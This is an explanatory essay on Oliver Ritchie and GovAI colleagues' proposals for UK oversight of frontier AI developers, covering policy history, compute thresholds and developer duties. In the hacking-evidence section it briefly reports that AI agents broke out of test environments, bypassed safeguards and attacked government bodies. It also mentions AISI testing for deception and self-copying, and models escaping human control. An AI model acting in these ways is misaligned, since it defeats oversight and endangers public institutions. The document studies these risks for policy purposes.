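# Oliver Ritchie's proposals for UK oversight of frontier AI developers

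## The chapter, its authors and UK policy before it

In July 2025 Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, researchers at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed that the United Kingdom create a flexible regulator for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends principles-based rules, under which the law sets the outcome a company must achieve and largely leaves the method to the company. It sketches three duties for developers: not to impose intolerable risks on society, to protect their models from theft, and to give relevant information to regulators, to firms that build on the models and to users. The regulator would supervise the companies and could take enforcement action. It would draw on the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that already tests advanced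 models, though the authors lean towards keeping AISI separate, as a source of expertise inside government.

### The text and its authors

*From Turing to Tomorrow* is a book chapter by joint first authors Oliver Ritchie and Markus Anderljung, with Tom Rachman as third author. The version in circulation is a preprint of 3 July 2025, from before acceptance and peer review. GovAI's page for the chapter does not name a book, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that one had been published. Much of the chapter is a history of British AI policy, and its recommendations also cover copyright, discrimination, misinformation, biological design tools, AI agents and jobs.

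The proposal for frontier developers fills only a couple of pages, and its wording is tentative. The authors introduce the three duties with "for example" and say what the best option for AISI "might include". These details are illustrations rather than draft legislation, and it would be a mistake to hold the authors to them.

Before working on AI policy, Ritchie was a civil servant at HM Treasury, the finance ministry, where he advised ministers on issues including tax reform, decarbonisation and corruption, according to GovAI's staff page *Oliver Ritchie*. During the pandemic he led the team that briefed the Chancellor on the economics and science of Covid-19. He then worked on UK AI policy at GovAI and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, lists him as its UK Policy Lead on its *Oliver Ritchie*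 page. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months the training of systems larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.

In summer 2026 Ritchie returned to the idea alone, in an essay on his own newsletter titled *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The title refers to Andy Burnham, the Labour politician whom AISI's directors address as prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Ritchie writes that he cares "deeply about the Labour party", calls the essay a pitch, and spends much of it arguing that a regulator would win votes. His proposals are also more definite than those in the chapter. He wants a new dedicated regulator and compulsory testing before release. Anderljung and Rachman co-wrote the chapter but not the essay, so the essay isn't evidence of their views.

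### What the chapter does not propose

The chapter does not recommend putting AISI on a statutory footing, though readers who know the British debate may assume it does. A statutory footing would mean that an Act of Parliament set AISI's existence, duties or powers, which now rest only on a minister's decision. Ritchie and colleagues also do not ask for AISI to have a legal right of access to companies' models.

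The statutory plan came from the government a year earlier. On 26 July 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024), that legislation on the most powerful models would place the institute "on a statutory footing" and give it "a permanent remit" to make AI safer. The following January, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers agreed to keep supporting the institute and repeated that they intended to make it a statutory body.

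A statutory body need not have any power over companies, and ministers seem to have intended little for AISI. In their January 2025 response to a report by the Commons science committee, they presented the statutory footing as a way to strengthen AISI's lead in voluntary work with developers, according to a summary in *Governance of AI* by Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon.

Compulsory access to models was a separate idea that also began elsewhere. Labour first planned a short bill that would have made companies hand over their models to AISI for testing, The Guardian reported in *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025). The campaign group ControlAI goes further and wants to make AISI the regulator. It says the government has already promised this, but ministers promised a statutory body without mentioning enforcement powers. The question of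 access was still open in November 2026, when MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over it among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### Regulating the use of AI: the 2023 white paper

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build. The phrase "frontier AI regulation" became common in 2023, when Anderljung and others published a paper about models whose capabilities might threaten public safety.

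Governments can regulate such systems at two stages. Point-of-use regulation covers how people apply AI in a particular sector, and that sector's existing regulator enforces it. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a mortgage, the financial regulator looks at the bank's decisions. Model-level regulation covers how the model itself is developed, tested and released, and it binds the developer however customers use the model. A country can have both, but Britain has relied on point-of-use regulation.

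This preference predates ChatGPT. In a July 2022 policy paper, Boris Johnson's government said Britain should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Rishi Sunak's government kept this approach in its white paper of 29 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The white paper gave existing regulators five principles to follow. Ministers recognised that large general-purpose models might not fit this scheme, but they thought it "premature" to take specific action on them and feared that early rules would stifle innovation.

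There was a decent case for this. Existing regulators know their sectors, and *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a journal article on the white paper, argued that relying on them could produce governance suited to each context. Industry approved as well. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, ministers listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters. (Companies tend to like rules that fall mainly on their customers, so the endorsement proves less than ministers made of it.)

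Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, was much less impressed. He told the Lords that the policy came down to "toothless exhortation" by sectoral regulators, and that it failed altogether to regulate AI development where no regulator existed. His second complaint describes the gap the chapter's authors want to fill. A developer may sell one model to banks, hospitals and schools. Each has a regulator, but the white paper gave no regulator the job of checking how the developer had trained the model or whether it was fit to release.

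### The AI Security Institute and the Seoul commitments

Sunak's government dealt with the risks of frontier AI by spending money and hiring experts. In 2023 it put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which at first focused largely on national capability and the adoption of AI. That June it turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the open letter calling for a pause. In November, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

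In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said the institute's purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The tests would cover, among other things, whether a model helps people acquire weapons or commit cyber-attacks, how easily users can break its safeguards, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself without their help.

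In the same paper, ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", and that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies shared information with it voluntarily, which worked better in its early years than many people expected. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Britain had built a testing institute that "moves as quickly as a tech startup", and that its staff began large-scale tests as soon as his company gave them access.

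In Munich on 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the name better fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Ritchie and colleagues suspect that ministers also wanted to match the language of the new Trump administration, in whose circles "AI safety" had become an awkward phrase. They see no change in the institute's fundamental objectives.

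Sunak was ambivalent about legislation. Shortly before the Bletchley summit he said that developers should not be left "marking their own homework", but in the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. By February 2024 his ministers expected that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but they judged the sector-by-sector approach good enough for now. In the meantime, they obtained voluntary promises from leading developers, who signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-chaired in May 2024. The signatories agreed to adopt frameworks for keeping the risks of their models tolerable.

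### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was the first time a party about to govern Britain had committed to model-level rules. The promise was fairly narrow, since it left the point-of-use system in place and would have affected very few firms.

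The wording softened almost at once in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws. Ministers undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names bills in brackets after neighbouring promises, such as the Employment Rights Bill, but names none after the sentence on AI. Many observers had expected an AI bill, and Euronews (2024) reported that the government had stopped short of one.

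Kyle's statement nine days later was firmer. Besides setting out the plan for AISI, he promised that the law would apply to a small number of developers, create no new rules for people who use AI, and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". He said a consultation would follow "shortly".

The consultation on AI legislation did not follow, although ministers kept promising it. In October 2024 the junior minister Feryal Clark again said it would begin "shortly", and appeared to back away from the statutory footing for AISI, as Hersey reported in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says* (2024). A few weeks later Kyle seemed to restore the plan, telling a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor.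 The January 2025 response to the action plan gave spring 2025 as the date. On 31 March, when an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course".

Ritchie and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the delay, the fear of losing investment, particularly from American companies that can easily take their money elsewhere. Kyle, who had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" when in opposition, talked in office about the need for humility and "statecraft" in dealing with companies that he said were outspending the entire British state on innovation. Growth was the government's first priority, and it had little money for public services, so it was counting on AI to help with both. Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote in his introduction to the action plan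 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

American politics added to the hesitation. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the repeated postponements to fears of a backlash from the Trump administration and said that the bill would now wait until the summer. On 7 June 2025, The Guardian reported a further delay. Ministers had dropped the short bill in favour of a more "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright, which the Lords and the Commons had just clashed over repeatedly in separate legislation. This was bad news for anyone who wanted rules for frontier developers soon, because the bill would come later and would involve a dispute that had little to do with dangerous models.

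GovAI's authors released their chapter less than four weeks after that report. A year after Labour took office, the government had apparently not published even the consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The law firm RPC, in *Part 1* (2026), could still find no draft bill on 1 June 2026.

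## The case for and against regulating the models themselves

Ritchie and his co-authors would keep Britain's rules on how AI is used and add rules on the models themselves. Their main reason is that a developer knows more than its customers about what a model can do, and can change it in ways they cannot, for example by altering the training data or teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that buys access to a model can choose where to use it, but can't remove what the model has learned about pathogens. A rule that binds only the hospital therefore applies to an organisation that can do little about that danger.

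The dangers also come from the same abilities as the benefits. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Ritchie and colleagues apply this point to cyber-attacks, biological weapons, mass persuasion and fraud. They expect that general-purpose frontier systems will often acquire such abilities first.

Their last reason, which they admit is more speculative, is that if thousands of services run on a handful of models, a fault in one model could cause failures across the economy. Governments supervise the largest banks directly for similar reasons. The comparison is useful but loose, because a failing bank endangers others through the money it owes them, whereas a faulty model would repeat the same mistake in many places, and some customers could switch to a competitor. The risk of widespread failures is a better argument for reliability standards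 than for rules about catastrophe.

### The evidence of danger

In 2025 the evidence was fairly thin. The authors thought the models of early 2024 were unlikely to raise the risks much, citing studies suggesting that models of GPT-4's level could mildly boost a lay person's ability to carry out a biological attack, but not an expert's. They found later models more worrying because OpenAI had rated its own o1 and o3 systems "medium" risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On the scale, which OpenAI had also written, medium meant that a model gave meaningful help to existing experts trying to create a known threat.

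Not all later evidence on biology has pointed towards greater danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots had already turned beginners into capable biologists, but it is less informative about people with training or the stronger models released since. A trial of that size could also miss a small effect.

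The evidence on hacking is much stronger. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that AISI found two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Breese (2026) described in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* growing reports that agents built by American labs had behaved unpredictably and attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wrote that agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

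These incidents strengthen the case for model-level rules more than ordinary misuse would. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Breese that only the agents' developers and deployers could have changed the outcome. OpenAI was both in the cases he was discussing, so there was no bank or hospital in between for an existing regulator to supervise. The case for regulating developers is therefore stronger than in July 2025, although it now depends more on cyber-attacks than on the biological evidence the authors cited.

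### Whether rules on use are enough

Ritchie and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng for the common objection that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. They answer that many industries have rules for both the product and its use. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not sell it on. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also each have separate duties.

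This answer defeats the objection as a general principle, but testing models is still difficult. A medicines regulator tests a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, whereas a general-purpose model has no stated purpose, so its examiners have to guess which of its many possible uses matter.

In his 2026 essay, Ritchie adds an argument about efficiency. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), it can ask a few developers to deal with this once, or ask thousands of businesses that use their models and lack the expertise. He compares combining rules on models with rules on their use to traffic law, which governs how people drive and also requires cars to have seatbelts. The efficiency argument is sound where the problem lies in the model itself. However, the burden on businesses would fall only if existing regulators dropped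 or avoided duplicate demands, and he doesn't say how the government would make them do so.

Ritchie also claims that only developers can fix some harms. His examples are models that start sexual conversations with children, models that help someone hack a bank or build a biological weapon, and models that escape human control. The last example fits his claim best. The first is weaker than he suggests, because a company that runs a chatbot for children can add its own filters and age checks.

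Open-weight models are a harder problem for Ritchie because their developers publish the model files, which anyone can download and alter. The committee noted that Chinese companies are releasing more of these models, which are hard to control after release. A British rule could bind a developer that wants to do business in Britain, but it would do little about files already on the internet.

In their history of the debate, Ritchie and colleagues mention the criticism that frontier regulation would centralise power, but they never answer it. Large companies can afford legal costs that would put a small rival out of business. Limiting the law to a handful of very rich developers would reduce this problem, at least until a smaller company approached the frontier.

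### The cost to growth

The authors give more weight to economic objections. Critics argue that if AI is important to growth, the government needs a good reason to burden the companies that make it. The authors reply that ministers can write lighter rules, and that most of the economic gain will come from using AI rather than developing it. Competition limits what developers can charge, so their customers keep much of the value. They also warn that an accident could turn the public against AI, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did with nuclear power.

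MPs on the committee made a similar argument about trust. Using OECD estimates, they said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, but that Britain would get the full benefit only if people and businesses trusted the technology. That is plausible, but neither the MPs nor Ritchie and colleagues show that a frontier law would create that trust, and people might adopt useful products anyway.

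The point about adoption shows that Britain can benefit from AI without doing whatever it takes to attract developers. But it also makes access to the models more important, since British businesses can only adopt models they can buy. The strength of the growth objection therefore depends on how likely developers are to withhold their products.

### Whether companies would withhold their models

Britain is a fairly small market, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that companies might leave it rather than meet requirements they don't already follow. The European Union is more likely to set rules that companies then apply worldwide, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Ritchie and colleagues see less prospect of a "London Effect", so they propose staying close to what companies have already promised and what the EU already requires.

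Researchers at GovAI have since studied how often companies hold models back. Their paper, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in late June 2026, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

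Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK (about 26 models) and 11% in the EU. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video were affected more than text models. Meta held back the most, about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.

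So regulation does delay models, and it would be wrong to wave this away. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, said that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules, as Markeviciute (2026) reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. But the details are less alarming than the totals:

- Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.
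- Delays generally became rarer over the period. In the first five months of 2026 companies withheld no publicly released model from either market.
- Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet Britain had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

The last finding suggests that a regulator's conduct can matter as much as the text of the law, which is encouraging for a country designing a new one. The method has limits, though, because a company that dislikes a law has a motive to publicly blame it for a delay that had other causes. Counting releases also gives a short delay to a minor model the same weight as the permanent loss of an important one.

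The study can't show what a frontier law would do, because hardly any such law was in force. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed models, a result that Figueiredo (2026) put in the headline of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. Compulsory testing before release could also cause a new kind of delay, unless officials tested each model while its developer was still preparing to launch it.

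On this evidence, the risk of losing access to models is modest for a law that stays close to existing promises. It would grow if a British regulator could veto releases. Even light British regulation doesn't guarantee access. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, and the GovAI researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

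### Access to American models as a defence

Some opponents of regulation argue that Britain needs the best American models to protect itself. If someone used one of them to start a pandemic, they say, the virus would reach Britain whether or not Britain had banned the model, but a ban would leave British scientists without a tool that might help them find a cure.

Ritchie accepts that access to powerful models can help defenders, but argues that its value depends on the type of risk. He calls a risk defence-dominant if it is easier to protect yourself than to cause harm, and offence-dominant if the reverse is true. Access is most valuable against defence-dominant risks, because defenders gain more from it than attackers do. He classes engineered viruses as offence-dominant, since an attacker whose virus fails can try again, while people keep dying if a vaccine doesn't work at once. Against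 such risks, open access may do little for defenders and could also arm an attacker in Britain.

He adds that Britain can still prevent many harms within its own borders. If a model can be prompted into sexual conversations with children, Britain can keep it off the British market, and permissive American rules make little difference.

The distinction is more helpful for viruses than for hacking, where the 2026 evidence is strongest. A model that finds a software flaw can help the owner fix it before anyone attacks. The committee pointed out that this only protects a service when someone can identify the affected systems and install the fix, so the advantage may go to whoever moves faster. In a written statement of 12 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences.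 The argument for access therefore still largely holds for cyber-security, but it supports giving defenders early access, which a regulator could arrange, more than it supports having no rules.

### Bargaining power and public opinion

Ritchie also thinks domestic rules would strengthen Britain abroad. A country with a regulator can refuse a product, so it has something to offer in negotiations with companies and other governments. It can also show them evidence of which rules work.

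This is the weakest of his new arguments. A threat to refuse a model is not very credible if everyone knows that the government badly wants it, and he gives no example of a country winning concessions this way. He cites the Bletchley summit as proof that Britain can lead, but Britain did so without a frontier AI law, which if anything supports the case against having one.

Ritchie's claim that the public favours regulation is better supported. He cites a poll from early 2025 in which 78% of people in the UK believed the government should regulate AI technologies. In a December 2025 poll, 89% wanted a new independent AI regulator. In 2026, 85% thought the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, as did 79% of the group most hopeful about AI.

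Ritchie paraphrases these results and doesn't give the wording of the questions. The three findings concern different things, so the rise from 78% to 89% and the fall to 85% aren't a trend. As he describes the polls, the pollsters didn't ask people whether they preferred rules on models or rules on uses, or whether they would accept a law that delayed new products. The results are therefore good evidence that voters like the idea of AI regulation, but they only weakly support the claim that voters want his version.

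Ritchie also makes an electoral argument for a regulator. He believes it could appeal to voters tempted by Reform UK or the Greens, and he predicts that every year until 2029 will bring an AI incident more prominent than the Mythos affair. That prediction is easier to check than the claim about voters, because polls on support for a law don't measure how many people would change their vote over it.

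### The government's position in December 2026

Starmer's proposed bill never became law, and Burnham's government has been reluctant to revive it. In September 2026 Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But Breese reported that at Labour's conference that month Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape or outwit human control. He said the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

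The copyright argument is poor. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban, and it can avoid that risk by buying licences. More importantly, Britain gets most of its frontier models from abroad. Ritchie and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that a company can train a model in a country with looser copyright rules and then sell it in the UK. Narayan's supposed ban would not apply to that model.

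Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. This is stricter than anything in the chapter, which recommends letting developers continue under supervision. Ritchie's essay comes a little closer, since he lists blocking the creation of some models among the possible remedies. A ban would need a definition that courts could apply, but Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Breese that superintelligence "is not a defined legal concept".

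Narayan (2026) sounded more open to legislation on 12 October, when he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created inspectors to enforce them. He meant that the state needs expertise as well as laws. The comparison was odd because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce as well as expertise, while Narayan had no bill.

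In November, the committee called for legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Burnham then told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could cause significant harm (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The prime minister responded by promising to seek major international safeguards ahead of the G20 summit that Britain will host in Manchester in November 2027.

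On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law outright. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the leading models if it legislated, and he opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He thought no country could pass such a law on its own. He said dealing with AI was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

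Reynolds is right that Parliament can't slow down laboratories in California or China, and Ritchie concedes that Britain has little power over them. But as Byrne replied, Parliament can set conditions for AI sold in Britain. The government seemed to accept this in October, when it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The GovAI study offers only limited support for Reynolds's remaining objection, that companies would withhold their models.

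## Which developers a law would cover and what it would require

A law on "the most powerful AI models" has to define them. Ritchie and colleagues start from training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They think this is probably the simplest measure and suggest that larger models could face stricter requirements.

Much of the progress in AI since 2010 has come from using more compute. The authors calculate that the compute used for the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. Developers have to reserve chips before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. Because the largest training runs are so expensive, a high compute threshold would not cover start-ups and universities.

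### A fixed or a moving threshold

The proposals include two thresholds. One is fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other moves over time to cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest one at that point. The phrase "or at least" joins them, so it isn't clear whether a government should pick one or cover any model that meets either.

If the largest model took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the moving threshold would be 5×10²⁵. It would cover a model trained with 8×10²⁵ FLOP, which the fixed threshold misses. If a competitor then trained a model with 2×10²⁷ FLOP, the moving threshold would rise to 2×10²⁶, and the law would no longer cover the smaller model, even though that model hadn't changed. A model trained with 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP would also fall outside the law unless the fixed threshold applied too.

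| Invented model | Thresholds it passes when the largest model is at 5×10²⁶ | Thresholds it passes when the largest model is at 2×10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 8×10²⁵ FLOP | Moving only | Neither |
| 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP | Both | Fixed only |

The starting figure is realistic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the jump in the example would take around ten months, and a model that starts as the world's largest would fall below the moving threshold in about 17 months.

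Under a moving threshold, a developer's duties can end when a competitor trains a bigger model, which is too soon for some duties. If a model can help someone build a weapon, its developer should keep protecting it from theft even after it falls below the threshold. The moving threshold suits duties that a developer performs once, such as testing a new model before release.

The fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also projected that only about 11 models released in 2030 would be within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute. These projections are rough (the low and high scenarios for 2027 gave 10 and 80 models), but the gap between the two thresholds is large.

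There is no reliable public count of the models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP today. A list by Epoch AI, which seems to stop in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only two with estimates above 10²⁶. One of them, Grok-3, is estimated at 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP and came out in February 2025. Five months later, Ritchie and colleagues described 10²⁶ FLOP as more than any released model had used, so their fixed threshold was already out of date when they proposed it.

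Outsiders will find it hard to keep such a count. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the most capable systems are also the least transparent. When a developer doesn't publish the details, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A law would therefore have to make developers report their compute. Setting the moving threshold would also require a figure for the largest model in the world, whose developer might not do business in Britain.

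The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only a handful of models had passed that point when legislators proposed it, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI paper, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Act requires the European Commission to update the figure when necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Officials can put off using a power to change a threshold, so a British Act would do better to require a review every year.

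### What compute misses

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models improve their answers by working through a problem at length first, which uses more compute per question but adds nothing to the training total. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a lot in ability, and one model can do better because a customer pays for it to run longer. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

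Ritchie and colleagues accept that the threshold will need adjusting, and suggest also considering the data a model learned from, how many users it has, and whether it has particularly dangerous capabilities. Users are easy to count, but a new model has none when its developer is deciding whether to release it. User numbers are also a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which may take only one malicious user. Considering training data would help the law cover a smaller model that had learned from, say, the genomes of dangerous viruses.

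The law is meant to address dangerous capabilities, but someone has to test a model to find them, and the developer needs to know beforehand whether it must run the tests. The sensible solution is to use compute to determine which models need testing, and the test results to determine which further duties apply. The proposals don't include this explicitly, though it fits their suggestion of combining compute with other measures.

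A law also needs a rule for modified models. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted models this way would have to notice any dangerous ability that the later training added.

### Safety, security and transparency

The safety duty, which bars companies from imposing intolerable risks on society, is the hardest to define. A company would probably have to show what its model can do, how people might misuse it or lose control of it, which safeguards are in place, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the duty covers development as well as release, a company couldn't escape it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

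Ritchie and colleagues don't say who decides which risks are intolerable, and this is the biggest gap in their proposal. If companies decide, the law only holds them to limits they wrote themselves. Leaving the decision to the regulator would let unelected officials choose how much danger the public should accept. Ministers should probably set the limits in broad terms, with Parliament's approval, and the regulator should judge whether each company has stayed within them.

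The proposals also leave out who would bear the burden of proof, which could matter just as much. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it said that capability levels fixed in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and results from slower laboratory work were also ambiguous. With evidence like this, a company couldn't release its model if it had to prove that the risk was tolerable, but it could if the regulator had to prove that the risk was intolerable.

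The cybersecurity duty would require developers to prevent theft of their models. Someone who steals a model's files can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. To comply, a company would have to show who has access to the files and how it would detect and stop an intruder. The proposal doesn't specify how powerful an intruder the company must be able to stop. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Companies therefore couldn't comply with a law that literally required them to prevent theft, so the law should specify the kind of attacker they must resist. It should also address open-weight models, because a duty to prevent theft would not, on its own, restrict developers that publish their models' files.

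The transparency duty covers "relevant information" without defining "relevant", and different recipients need different information. A regulator might want full test results, while a firm building hospital software on a model needs to know where the model is unreliable. Ordinary users may only need a clear warning. Some information should stay confidential because, for example, the details of a weapons test could help a criminal.

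Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows what such disclosure might look like. The company promises to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use, with sensitive passages redacted. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome these reports but point out that Anthropic still decides what to redact and that its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. A legal duty to give the regulator the full version would largely solve this problem.

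### Principles or detailed rules

Ritchie and colleagues want the law to state its duties as principles because AI changes quickly. A list of tests written into an Act could be out of date before the Act took effect. Anthropic has had this problem with its own policy. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level of danger. In the 2026 version, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

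The drawback is uncertainty, because a company may not find out that its argument is too weak until the regulator rejects it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. The regulator would also need staff who could spot a bad argument from a company that knows far more about the model than they do.

Even rules written as principles tend to acquire detailed guidance. The EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to help them comply with the AI Act, and one of its commitments is to settle who in the company is responsible for managing serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a full report on how to interpret that seemingly simple commitment, and it includes a detailed checklist.

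This objection means that principles-based law may be more burdensome in practice than it looks on paper, but it isn't decisive, because a regulator can revise its guidance much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. Some duties are also better as firm rules from the start, such as a deadline for reporting a serious accident, where vagueness has no benefit.

### What companies promised at Seoul

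Among the existing rules and promises that Ritchie and colleagues would build on, they single out the Seoul commitments.

Sixteen companies made these commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original sixteen did not include DeepSeek, which Ritchie and colleagues count among the leading developers.

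In the Seoul text, each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk would become "intolerable", and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If safeguards could not keep risks below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies set these thresholds themselves, with advice from bodies they trust, including their home governments "as appropriate". The chapter's safety duty also uses the word "intolerable". If Parliament copied the Seoul text into law, companies would still decide what "intolerable" means.

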